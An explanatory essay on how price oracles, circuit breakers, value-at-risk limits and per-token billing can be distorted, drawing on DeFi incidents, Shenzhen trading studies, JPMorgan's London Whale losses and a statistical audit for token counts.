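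In July 2026 somebody deposited 250 SAUCE, worth a few dollars, with Bonzo Lend and sent Supra's program a price for the token about a trillion times too high. Every price message should carry a cryptographic signature from Supra's approved signers, but this one had only zeros in its place, and a flaw in the check let it through, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), which draws on Bonzo's preliminary report. Within seconds the depositor borrowed about $9.05 million. The false price stood for 45 minutes, until Supra's next regular update replaced it. Supra has since fixed the flaw.

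SAUCE's market price never moved, so the depth of its market gave no protection. Averaging would not have helped, because a trillionfold error in one block out of 150 still leaves the average billions of times too high. A second price provider would have exposed the error immediately, and this would have protected Bonzo if it refused to lend when the two disagreed.

### Bounds on jumps

A lender with only one source can still reject a reading that differs too much from the last one. Moonwell, another lending program, twice suffered losses that such a bound could have prevented. In November 2025 its oracle priced one unit of wrsETH, a crypto token that represents ether, at about 1.65 million ether. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that someone began borrowing against the overpriced token within 30 seconds.

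Three months later, Moonwell's oracle reported far too low a price for another asset it accepted, cbETH. This asset represents ether held by the exchange Coinbase and was worth about 1.12 ether, so the oracle should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. A configuration change on 15 February 2026 left out the multiplication. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle then reported cbETH at about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200. Protos adds that a Moonwell contributor had submitted the faulty code with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

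At $1.12, almost every loan backed by cbETH appeared to be in default, and automated traders repaid small debts in exchange for large amounts of collateral without having to manipulate anything. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) reports that they seized about 1,096 cbETH and left Moonwell with $1.78 million of uncovered debt. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) puts the net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million.

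A rule that rejected a 99.95% fall in price would have caught this one. Moonwell's staff noticed the problem within four minutes, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, and soon cut the caps on cbETH to almost nothing. That limited new business but didn't correct the price. Correcting it required a vote and a compulsory delay, which together took five days, and the recovery plan covers liquidations (forced sales of collateral) as late as 18 February.

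Bounds can also block a correct price after a real jump, as *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) warns, and strict bounds may leave no price at all. On 16 July 2026, prices on the exchanges behind one of CF Benchmarks' crypto price indices diverged so much that its error filter excluded every exchange, according to the company's *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026). A lender left without a price can safely stop making loans, but if it also stops selling collateral, it may be stuck with bad loans while the market falls.

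Bounds work best where somebody can say in advance what the price should be. According to the original proposal for Aave's ceilings, reproduced on the vote-tracking site Goverland, the prices of certain assets should never exceed a threshold that designers can set with high certainty. One such asset is wstETH, which represents ether that earns interest. Its exchange rate should rise slowly, so Aave takes a past rate, adds the most interest that could have accrued since, and caps the rate at the total. A similar ceiling would have suited USTRY, the Treasury-backed crypto token in the YieldBlox case, but it wouldn't work for THE or MNGO, whose prices can't be predicted in this way.

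Even a sound ceiling has to be updated, and a faulty update can set it too low. On 10 March 2026 an automated system run by Chaos Labs, Aave's risk manager, tried to update the past rate for wstETH from 1.1572 to about 1.2282, the rate seven days earlier. Aave's program allowed an increase of no more than 3% every three days, so the rate reached only 1.1919, but the system still gave it the higher figure's date. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains that this mismatch produced a ceiling of about 1.1939, below the true exchange rate, and Aave undervalued wstETH by 2.85%.

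That was enough to liquidate about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts whose owners had borrowed close to their limits. The liquidators gained about 499 ether, but Aave was left with no uncovered debt. The limit on the speed of updates had caused the error in another safety limit. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a reply to Chaos Labs, points out that a trial run against a copy of the live system would have revealed the problem. It also recommends asking, before approving such a system, what would happen if it made the most extreme update allowed.

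### Caps on quantity

A supply cap limits how many units of an asset a lender will accept as collateral. If a lender accepts at most 50,000 units, each worth $2, and lends up to 75% of their reported value, doubling the reported price adds $75,000 to the largest possible loan, but it could add millions without a cap.

A supply cap does little, however, when the price can be wrong by any amount. No workable cap would have been low enough to exclude Bonzo's 250 SAUCE. The lender also needs to cap the total debt it allows against that kind of collateral, to limit its loss whatever the price.

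Caps turn away honest customers, so there is steady pressure to raise them. For example, Chaos Labs (2025) proposed raising the caps on two assets in one of Aave's markets after demand had grown. It bases its recommendations on simulations of user behaviour, market depth and the effect of sales on the price. Of these, market depth matters most to a lender worried about false prices. If demand for loans doubles but the market for the collateral doesn't grow, doubling the cap doubles the amount at risk while the price stays as easy to move as before.

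The adversary got around Venus's supply cap of 14.5 million THE. Over about nine months, they built up deposits of some 12.2 million, which was within the rules. On 15 March, they sent about 36 million more straight to the program's account without using the deposit function. Venus checked the cap only when somebody made a normal deposit, but it calculated the value of existing deposits from everything in the account. The transfer therefore greatly increased the adversary's borrowing power without adding to the figure that Venus compared with the cap. At the peak, 53.2 million THE counted as collateral, 3.67 times the cap.

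Judging by the figures in the post-mortem, Venus lent up to about 53% of the value of THE. At the false price of $0.51, a position at the cap would have supported a loan of about $3.9 million, but the adversary borrowed about $14.9 million. When the buying stopped, the price collapsed, and forced sales of some 42 million THE helped push it to about $0.22, below where it had started. Venus was left with about $2.15 million of unpaid debt. The size of the position did as much damage as the false price, because the market could not absorb that much THE at anywhere near its quoted price.

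A 2023 audit had identified the transfer route, but the route was judged to have "no negative side effects", and Venus left it in place. Venus now plans to check the cap whenever the account's balance increases, however the crypto tokens arrive.

### Comparing the loss with the cost

*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) combined averaging, an automatic halt and other defences, and reduced the price distortion in simulated attacks from 55.56% to less than 5%. However, the researchers chose the simulated attacks, and a real adversary would adapt to the defences. A designer also needs to know the largest loss that a wrong price permits and the cost of producing that price.

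The formula from Müller and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Suppose a lender accepts up to $100,000 of a crypto token, measured at its true price, and lends 75% of the reported value. The token's only market is a pool with $1 million on the dollar side. An adversary who defaults gives up the collateral, so their gain before costs is the loan minus $100,000.

| Reported price, as a multiple of the true price | Largest loan | Gain before costs | Cost of moving the price |
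|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $121,000 |
| 10 | $750,000 | $650,000 | $1.48 million |
| 100 | $7.5 million | $7.4 million | $8.1 million |
| 1,000 | $75 million | $74.9 million | $29.7 million |

The loan grows in proportion to the distortion, while the cost grows roughly with its square root, so the gain eventually exceeds the cost if the lender has enough money to lend. A designer who tested only the first three rows would miss this and conclude that the lender was safe. In a deeper market, the gain still exceeds the cost eventually, but only at a larger distortion. A cap of $500,000 on total debt prevents this, because the adversary could then gain at most $400,000, and reaching the cap would require a price 6.7 times too high, at a cost of about $970,000.

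The cost column applies only when the adversary has to trade. At Bonzo a forged message replaced the trading, and at Moonwell the lender made the error itself, so the cost was close to zero in both cases. A high cost also doesn't always deter an adversary. The adversary at Venus appears to have lost money on the blockchain, and the investigators suspect that the adversary had bet on the price of THE elsewhere. It is therefore worth checking whether the lender could cover the largest remaining loss if the cost were zero.

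Curve could not easily repay borrowers after the LlamaLend attack. They had lost about 822,475 crvUSD, and Curve's treasury held about 14,278, according to the *sDOLA-long2 Repayment Funds Source Proposal* (2026). It proposed using some of the $1.14 million in fees that Curve had earned on other blockchains but not yet collected, but warned that converting them could bring in much less.

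## Trading halts triggered by price moves

A stock exchange usually stops trading after a sudden fall to keep people from panicking. It accepts that the price has fallen, whereas a lender that rejects a sudden jump in a price feed suspects that the reading is wrong. The problem with trading halts is that traders know in advance where the limit is and what will happen when the market reaches it.

US exchanges stop trading in all stocks when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the levels that trigger these halts.

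| Fall in the S&P 500 | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can happen at most once a day. Exchanges test them every year. NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced the most recent test for 11 April.

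Many countries also set daily price limits on individual stocks, so trading continues but only within, say, 10% of the previous close. The US instead uses limit up-limit down, a system of price bands that can pause trading in a single stock. It followed the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded for one cent, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms.

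Trading halts are meant to limit disorderly trading, in which people sell because others are selling until too few buyers are left to set a sensible price. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this to a bank run. The halts use the percentage change in price as a proxy for disorder. An exchange's rule filing in the Federal Register (2011) describes them as "a speed bump for extremely rapid market declines" and adds that they should not prevent the market from adjusting to a new level. But a 7% fall does not show whether traders have panicked over a rumour or correctly concluded that a pandemic will shut down the economy.

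For their first ten years, the US halts used an even cruder unit, points on the Dow Jones index. In 1988, the year after the index lost 22.6% in a day, exchanges set the first trigger at a fall of 250 points, or about 12%. By July 1996, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%, according to *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order in which the US markets regulator, the SEC, made the present rules permanent. This is the same kind of drift as in the lift whose passengers grow heavier.

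The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, and on 27 October 1997 the index reached it by falling about 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the next trigger, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the market had fallen by at least as large a percentage as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence of a shortage of buyers. The exchanges switched to percentage triggers in 1998.

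Triggering the US halts on purpose would be very expensive, because an adversary would have to move the prices of hundreds of heavily traded stocks to push the index down 7%. Pushing one small company's stock to its daily limit takes far less money. The Working Group considered basing the US halts on the price of a single product, such as a futures contract on the index, but its industry members preferred the index because a burst of orders can briefly distort the price of one product.

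### Large investors in Shenzhen

*Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) examines who trades when a stock reaches its daily price limit, using account records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange for 2012 to 2015. During that period, ordinary Chinese stocks could move at most 10% a day. News reports and some enforcement cases had described speculators who pushed stocks up to the limit and sold them the next day.

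Suppose some good news justifies a rise of 8%, and speculators buy until the stock closes at the 10% limit. Because the limit hides how much people were willing to pay, other investors can't tell the next morning whether the stock would have risen 15% without it. Some of them offer a higher price, and the speculators sell to them.

The researchers put all institutions in one group and divided individuals into five by their average stock balance in the previous year: under 100,000 yuan, 100,000 to 500,000, 500,000 to 5 million, 5 to 10 million, and over 10 million. They call the top group large investors. On a typical day, only 44 of the about 4,000 accounts that traded a given ordinary stock belonged to this group.

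Ordinary stocks closed at the upper limit 21,005 times. On those days, large investors bought a net 0.69% of the stock's floating shares (those available for trading), and the next day they sold a net 0.51%. Both amounts exceed the group's average daily turnover of 0.44%. Individuals with less than 5 million yuan sold on the day of the limit and bought the day after. Institutions bought on both days, and the group with 5 to 10 million yuan did little on either.

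Prices moved as the scheme requires. After closing at the limit, a stock opened 2.44% higher the next morning, measured against similar stocks. The gain peaked at 2.59% on the second day, but after 120 trading days the stock was 1.21% below its close at the limit. The reversal was greater the more the large investors had bought.

Stocks that rose between 9% and 10% without closing at the limit opened 0.51% lower the next morning. The news behind a 9.5% rise can't differ much from the news behind a 10% rise, so the limit itself seems to matter. Large investors also bought and resold around rises of 8% and 9%, but in much smaller amounts. Some of those trades may have been failed attempts to reach the limit.

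Another possible explanation is that large investors are simply good at buying ahead of people who chase rising prices, with or without a limit. To test this, Chen, Gao and colleagues followed 119 stocks that the exchange moved to a tighter limit of 5%. The exchange did this to companies with two consecutive years of losses or very low net assets, labelling them "special treatment" stocks. Investors could usually foresee the label two or three months ahead from the company's results, so its arrival tightened the limit without giving them new information about the company.

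| Situation | Large investors' net trading that day, as a share of floating shares | The next day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stock closes at the 10% limit | Bought 0.69% | Sold 0.51% |
| One of the 119 stocks rises more than 5%, before the tighter limit | Bought 0.11% | Bought a little more |
| One of the 119 stocks closes at the 5% limit | Bought 0.15% | Sold 0.05% |

The switch from buying to selling on the second day is the best evidence that the limit causes the behaviour. The price reversal between the 11th and 120th trading days was also larger under the tighter limit, by a total of 17.4 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because rises of "more than 5%" before the change include some much bigger than 5%, and the amounts traded are small. Rises above 4% also became more common under the 5% limit, and Chen, Gao and colleagues attribute this to large investors' buying. Part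 of the increase may arise because a 10% rise that once took a day now takes two days of about 5% each.

When a stock closed at the lower limit, large investors sold, and they sold a little more the next day. They did not follow the reverse strategy. To profit from pushing a stock down, they would have had to sell borrowed shares and buy them back more cheaply the next day. China had allowed such short selling for some stocks since 2010, but it remained difficult and expensive. At the end of 2015, short positions in Shenzhen amounted to less than 0.005% of tradable shares.

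Prices still overshot there. Stocks that closed at the lower limit opened another 1.13% down the next morning, then recovered over the following 60 trading days. An overshoot near a limit alone therefore does not show that somebody pushed the price.

### Why fear of a halt can bring it about

Traders often suspect that prices accelerate as they approach a limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can happen without a manipulator. An earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains the mechanism.

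Two groups of investors disagree about how fast a stock's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy more of the stock. This is reasonably safe while the market is open, because they can sell some shares whenever bad news arrives. During a halt they can't sell, and a further fall could leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to repay everything they borrowed by the time the market closes, which means selling shares to the pessimists. The price must fall to what the pessimists think the stock is worth before they will buy.

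Suppose the optimists own 90% of the wealth and value the stock at $100, while the pessimists value it at $90. In an open market the price is about $99, the average of the two values weighted by wealth. At the moment of a halt it is $90, although nobody has changed their mind about the company. The smaller the pessimists' share of the wealth, the bigger the drop. With equal wealth, the price would have started near $95 and fallen only about $5.

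Investors anticipate the halt, so the optimists begin to sell before it. Bad news then lowers the price both by making the stock less valuable and by bringing the halt closer. Volatility rises near the trigger, and so does the chance of reaching it. No single investor in the model is big enough to move the price.

The draft warns that a tighter limit tends to reduce the gap between a day's highest and lowest prices while increasing volatility within the day, so an exchange that judged the rule by the daily range might conclude that it was working. It also warns against setting the trigger from price records that predate the rule. Those records don't include the extra selling that the rule causes, so they make halts look rarer than they will be.

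The 2017 draft concluded that halts make investors worse off. In the 2024 version, halts can make them better or worse off, depending on why they trade. Some hold a risk they can't bear and sell to someone who can, so a halt leaves them stuck with it. Others trade on mistaken beliefs, and a halt may stop them from making a bad trade. To judge whether a halt would help, an exchange would need to know which motive matters more, and it can't learn that from prices.

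Chen, Petukhov and colleagues also tested the model on S&P 500 futures. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that they used trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate and trading increased. The model predicts both changes, but it is hard to attribute them to the halt because the market gets close to a trigger only after a large fall, when prices tend to be volatile anyway.

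### China, January 2016

After a turbulent 2015, China's securities regulator added a market-wide circuit breaker to the limits on individual stocks. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese stocks, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%.

The rule took effect on 4 January 2016, and the index reached both triggers that day. After the first halt, its loss took seven minutes to grow from 5% to 7%. On 7 January the index reached both triggers again. The market opened at 9:30. Liu (2023) reports that it reopened from the first halt at 9:57 and hit the second trigger three minutes later. Excluding the halt, it had been open for about 15 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

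China's first trigger was tighter than the American one, even though Chinese prices are usually more volatile. The triggers for a short pause and a full closure were only two percentage points apart, compared with 13 points in the US (7% and 20%). Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The Working Group's account of October 1997 suggests a similar problem, since the two triggers then were also close together and the second closed the market.

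Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found signs that both the index and individual stocks accelerated towards the triggers. In Liu's data from 4 January, falls in one group of stocks predicted falls in another three seconds later, which suggests how selling spread in the minutes between reopening and closure. A market-wide halt gives investors a reason to sell in this way, because it stops them from selling any of their stocks, including those that have hardly fallen.

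Nobody knows how far the index would have dropped without the rule, and two days are a small sample. But the model can explain the rush without assuming that anyone tried to cause a halt, so no one would have needed enough money to push down 300 large stocks.

### Evidence against a magnet effect

Futures markets have had price limits for decades, and several studies of them found no pull towards the limit. *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect* (Du, Liu and Rhee, 2005) summarises this work. Kuserk and colleagues found no such pull in Treasury bond and commodity futures, and Hall and Korfman found none in five agricultural contracts. Arak and Cook found that Treasury bond futures prices reversed instead of accelerating on mornings after large overnight moves.

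Berkman and Steenbeek also found no pull toward the price limit in futures on Japan's Nikkei index, which traded in both Osaka and Singapore. They attributed this to the strong links between the two exchanges. This fits the model of Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, because traders who can still sell in Singapore have less reason to rush to sell in Osaka before a halt.

Du and colleagues found a magnet effect in 385 Korean stocks in 1998 and 1999. In the half hour before a stock hit its price limit, trading, volatility and order flow accelerated. Comparable stocks that did not hit the limit showed no such pattern. The acceleration was stronger under a 12% limit than under the 15% limit that replaced it. This last result is less convincing because the Korean market rose 66% in the first period and only 20% in the second.

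The US halts of March 2020 were a poor test, though they should have been the best one. The S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, but three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. That left hardly any trading before the halts to study.

The Working Group concluded that neither the 7% nor the 13% trigger had attracted prices. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, without reaching 13%. This suggests that the news was bad enough to take the market past 7% anyway. It doesn't show whether there was a magnet effect, in which fear of the halt made the market fall to 7% faster.

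The Working Group also credited the halts with calming the market, but the SEC found the evidence for this inconclusive. Prices did become steadier as each day went on, but they normally do after the first minutes of trading. The SEC saw no sign that the halts had done harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that people also bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

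The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to get out. The WFE has an interest in this result, but the finding has some independent support. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month. Prices accelerated before the limit, but trading volume fell in most cases. By the standard of Du and colleagues, acceleration without extra trading is a very weak magnet effect, and the fall in volume contradicts the model's prediction of a surge in trading.

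### Deliberate triggering and ordinary anticipation

Prices can accelerate near a limit because someone is pushing them or because people are afraid of being locked in or out, and price records alone can't distinguish these causes. The buyers' later trades are more informative. Someone who buys before the limit for fear of missing out on a rising stock wants to keep the shares, whereas someone who pushes the stock to its limit to exploit the next morning's buyers sells to them.

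Chen, Gao and colleagues could check which investors profited the next day because they had account records covering both days. Du and colleagues had data on trades and orders, which show that people hurried but not who profited. The studies of market-wide halts rely mostly on prices and volumes.

In the 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, a rule that halts trading after a large rise makes the price less likely to reach the trigger. Anticipation of a halt, as they model it, therefore can't easily explain a pull towards the upper limit in Shenzhen, though the comparison is loose because trading there can continue at the limit.

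The Shenzhen evidence still concerns groups rather than individuals, since Chen, Gao and colleagues did not try to identify manipulators. They point out that the scheme requires no conspiracy. Everyone can see a sharp rise during the day, and speculators who have never met can all decide to push it further. A regulator can investigate accounts that repeatedly buy at the limit and sell the next morning. But it can't reasonably punish people who sell because they expect a halt, so in that case it has to change the rule.

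### Other triggers

One simple change is to require a larger price move to trigger a halt. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%, citing China's experience. The Working Group rejected this after March 2020, and the SEC kept 7%. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the 2024 model, argues in Vereckey's article that the threshold should depend on a market's normal volatility, which would make it higher in China than in the US.

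Chen also doubts that the price level alone is a good trigger and wants regulators to look for more direct signs of disorder. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger in March 2020, and thinks trading could probably have continued. The exchanges have considered a trigger based on the number of individual stocks whose trading has paused. Very few had paused before the March 2020 halts, so such a rule might not have stopped the market. But many stocks had not yet opened, so this is weak evidence of how well the rule would detect a real panic.

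Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, propose a halt triggered by volatility instead of price. In their model, this reduces the extra volatility that a price trigger causes. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) uses a halt that begins when liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, falls too low. One reason for this choice is that it simplifies the mathematics.

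Volatility and liquidity triggers are closer to the actual concern than a percentage fall in price is, but the support for them comes from theory. Traders may also be able to trigger them deliberately in thinly traded stocks, where one person's trades can change the reading. In the liquidity model, a single participant's order can set off the halt.

An exchange could instead let officials decide when to halt trading. Du and colleagues cite the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's argument that such halts are less prone to a magnet effect than automatic ones. Traders then have no published threshold to trade ahead of, but they have to guess what the officials will do.

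## Limits that rely on figures from an interested party

Many limits depend on a figure that comes from someone with a stake in it. Banks estimate the risk of their own trading, and AI developers estimate how much computing they used for training. Distorting a market price requires trading, but changing one of these figures may take only a new spreadsheet, so the cost of distortion, C, consists almost entirely of the consequences of getting caught.

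### Value at risk

Banks often limit their traders by value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. A one-day VaR of $10 million at the 95% level means that the portfolio should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in twenty. With L for the day's loss,

P(L > VaR) = 5%.

The simplest way to estimate VaR is from past results. Suppose a portfolio's six worst losses in the last 100 trading days were $40 million, $22 million, $15 million, $12 million, $11 million and $10 million. It lost more than $10 million on five of the 100 days, so its 95% VaR is $10 million. Other models assume that daily results follow a bell curve around zero. The 95% VaR is then about 1.645 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of their spread, so anything that halves the estimated spread also halves the VaR.

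VaR lets a bank add up shares, bonds and currencies in one unit and set a single limit for a whole department. But it doesn't measure how large the losses are on the rare bad days. If the worst day in the example had cost $4 billion instead of $40 million, the VaR would still be $10 million. A trader can therefore take small risks of enormous losses that VaR undercounts.

The people who build the model also choose how many past days to include, which prices to use for contracts that hardly trade, and how far one position offsets another. Competent modellers disagree about all of these choices, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a new model is more accurate or was chosen because it reports less risk.

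### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

In 2012 the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, was investing about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what happened to this portfolio in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The title refers to the man who placed the trades, whom other traders called the "London Whale".

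In mid-January 2012, the office's VaR passed its limit of $95 million and pushed the entire bank over a separate limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The bank temporarily raised its overall limit to $140 million, with the approval of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. On 27 January, the office switched to a new VaR model. That day's VaR was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

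The office was now well within its limit without having sold anything, and its traders kept buying. The portfolio's net size, measured by the face value of the contracts, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. By the end of that year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

In its *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012), JPMorgan Chase said that an independent Model Review Group had approved the new model, and that the bank had raised the limit because it expected the model to produce a lower figure. The bank found errors in the model in May and went back to the old one. It also had to tell investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $129 million, not the $67 million it had first reported.

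The reviewers were independent of the investment office, though they worked for the same bank. Raising a limit in anticipation of a lower reading is defensible if the old model exaggerated the risk, as people in the office believed. But the bank was relying on the new model before it had finished checking it.

In its final report in January 2013, the bank's task force described the errors. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, which gives 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The mistake made the market look half as volatile as it was. That matches the size of the drop in VaR, but the new model differed from the old one in other ways,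 so the formula may not explain the whole drop.

The formula looks like carelessness, since nobody would choose it as a way to cheat, but the office's interest in a low figure still mattered. An error that doubled the VaR would have stopped the traders from working, and somebody would have gone through the spreadsheets the same afternoon. This error lowered the VaR, as the office wanted, and went uncorrected for more than three months. An interested party can produce a false reading without anyone lying, by checking unwelcome figures harder than welcome ones.

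Other risk measures showed the problem. The Senate report counts more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits and warning levels between January and April. Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed its output as "garbage". That estimate came close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because the model was meant to describe an extremely bad year. But the estimate should have made people ask why two models of the same portfolio disagreed so much.

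A bank can also test a VaR model by counting the days on which losses exceed the VaR. If daily results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed a halved VaR on about one day in five instead of one in twenty, or roughly 13 days in a quarter instead of three. That difference would be easy to notice, but it takes weeks to emerge, and this portfolio tripled in a quarter.

The test also needs honest figures for each day's profit or loss. The London traders supplied those too, so the bank's measure of risk and its separate check on that measure both depended on the same office. The traders had normally valued their contracts at the midpoint between the prices at which dealers offered to buy and sell. As losses grew, they began to choose more favourable prices within that range. By mid-March their valuations differed from the midpoints by about $432 million, and the bank later cut its reported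 income for the quarter by $459 million after tax.

### Other banks' models

JPMorgan's bad spreadsheet could have been a freak. Two studies suggest that the bias is more general.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines the trading risk that large banks in the US, Canada and Europe reported between 2002 and 2012. The international Basel rules allowed these banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) they needed. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains by reporting a low VaR. The study counts exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its VaR. At the 99% level that regulators use, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

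When a bank's capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the next quarter. Its reported risk had become too low when it could least afford to hold more capital. The pattern was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress.

A crisis complicates the interpretation because it reduces banks' capital and also produces losses that a model built honestly on data from calmer years wouldn't predict. The researchers therefore compared banks with one another within the same period. They also used a jump in the Basel rules, under which a bank's gain from underreporting depends on how many exceptions it has already had. Banks underreported more when they had more to gain from it, a pattern that a general crisis can't easily explain.

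The rules did contain a penalty. A bank's capital requirement was roughly its VaR times a multiplier, which started at 3 and rose with the number of exceptions in the past year, up to a maximum of 4. If the true VaR is $100 million, an honest bank needs $300 million.

| | Reported VaR | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | $100 million | 3 | $300 million |
| Report 30% too low, before exceptions build up | $70 million | 3 | $210 million |
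| Report 30% too low, at the maximum multiplier | $70 million | 4 | $280 million |

If results follow a bell curve, a VaR that is 30% too low will produce about 13 exceptions a year, more than enough to trigger the maximum multiplier. The bank still needs less capital than if it had reported its VaR accurately. On this arithmetic, any understatement of more than a quarter lowers the capital requirement, and larger understatements lower it further. The safeguard is the supervisor, who can order the bank to repair its model, but this depends on a person being willing to act.

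Loans give banks more time, because a bad loan may take years to default. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied what happened when Germany began letting banks use their own models of loan risk in 2007. Under the standard approach, the regulator set the capital required for each type of loan. The new approach let a bank estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a lower estimate reduced the required capital. Banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under different rules in the same economy.

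The banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank expected 1% of its borrowers to default, 1.5% to 2% did. Loans under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than those under the standard approach, yet they required significantly less capital. The financial crisis alone can't explain the difference, since it hit both groups.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans that their models made look safe. This suggests that the people who set the interest rates knew about the extra risk, and that the banks had a better measure of risk and used it when their own money was at stake.

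The Basel Committee, which writes the standards, agreed on a partial fix in 2017. A bank may still use its own models, but they can't reduce its total capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach requires $100 million and the bank's models give $50 million, the bank needs $72.5 million. This floor limits what a bank can gain from a false model, much as a cap on total debt protects a blockchain lender from a false price, but it doesn't make the models more accurate. It also forces a bank whose loans are very safe to hold capital it doesn't need.

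### Text tokens counted by the seller

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the text token, and they count the tokens themselves. The most capable reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cost tens of dollars per million tokens. Customers base their spending limits, including budgets for AI agents that run unattended, on these counts.

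A seller of text tokens profits from overstating usage, unlike a bank under a risk limit, which benefits from understating its risk. This makes the failure of a spending limit less obvious. If a customer caps a job at $100 and the seller inflates the token count by half, the customer still pays no more than $100 but gets only about $67 worth of work. The danger is that when jobs keep stopping unfinished, the customer will decide the cap was too low.

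A computer can split a text into tokens in an instant, but one obstacle to checking the count is that much of the billed text is hidden. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Inflation* that OpenAI billed for all of the reasoning its o1 and o3 models produced but returned only a short summary of it, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 models also returned summaries. The sellers have legitimate reasons to hide the full reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, attackers could study it for ways around the safety training, and it may contain private information.

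The other obstacle remains even when the customer can read every word, because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four text tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma and "Morocco". The seller could report that "Morocco" came out in three pieces, "Mor", "oc" and "co", and charge for the extra tokens without changing the answer. A customer who recounts the text in the usual way will get a lower number, but this doesn't prove that the seller misreported, because models do sometimes produce words in unusual pieces.

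### An audit for visible text

Artola Velasco and colleagues deal with this ambiguity statistically. In their audit, a trusted third-party auditor sends prompts to the seller and receives the answers and the text tokens that the seller reports for them. The auditor also has access to the model's probabilities for each next text token, so it can estimate how many text tokens the model would use, on average, to write that exact answer. The evidence from one answer, E, is the reported number of text tokens minus this estimate.

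One high count could be chance, so the auditor keeps a running score M, which starts at 1. After each answer the auditor multiplies it by

1 + λE,

where λ is a small number that sets how strongly the score reacts. If the seller is honest, E averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. A mathematical result about such scores then guarantees that an honest seller has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the audit lasts. The auditor flags the seller if the score passes 20.

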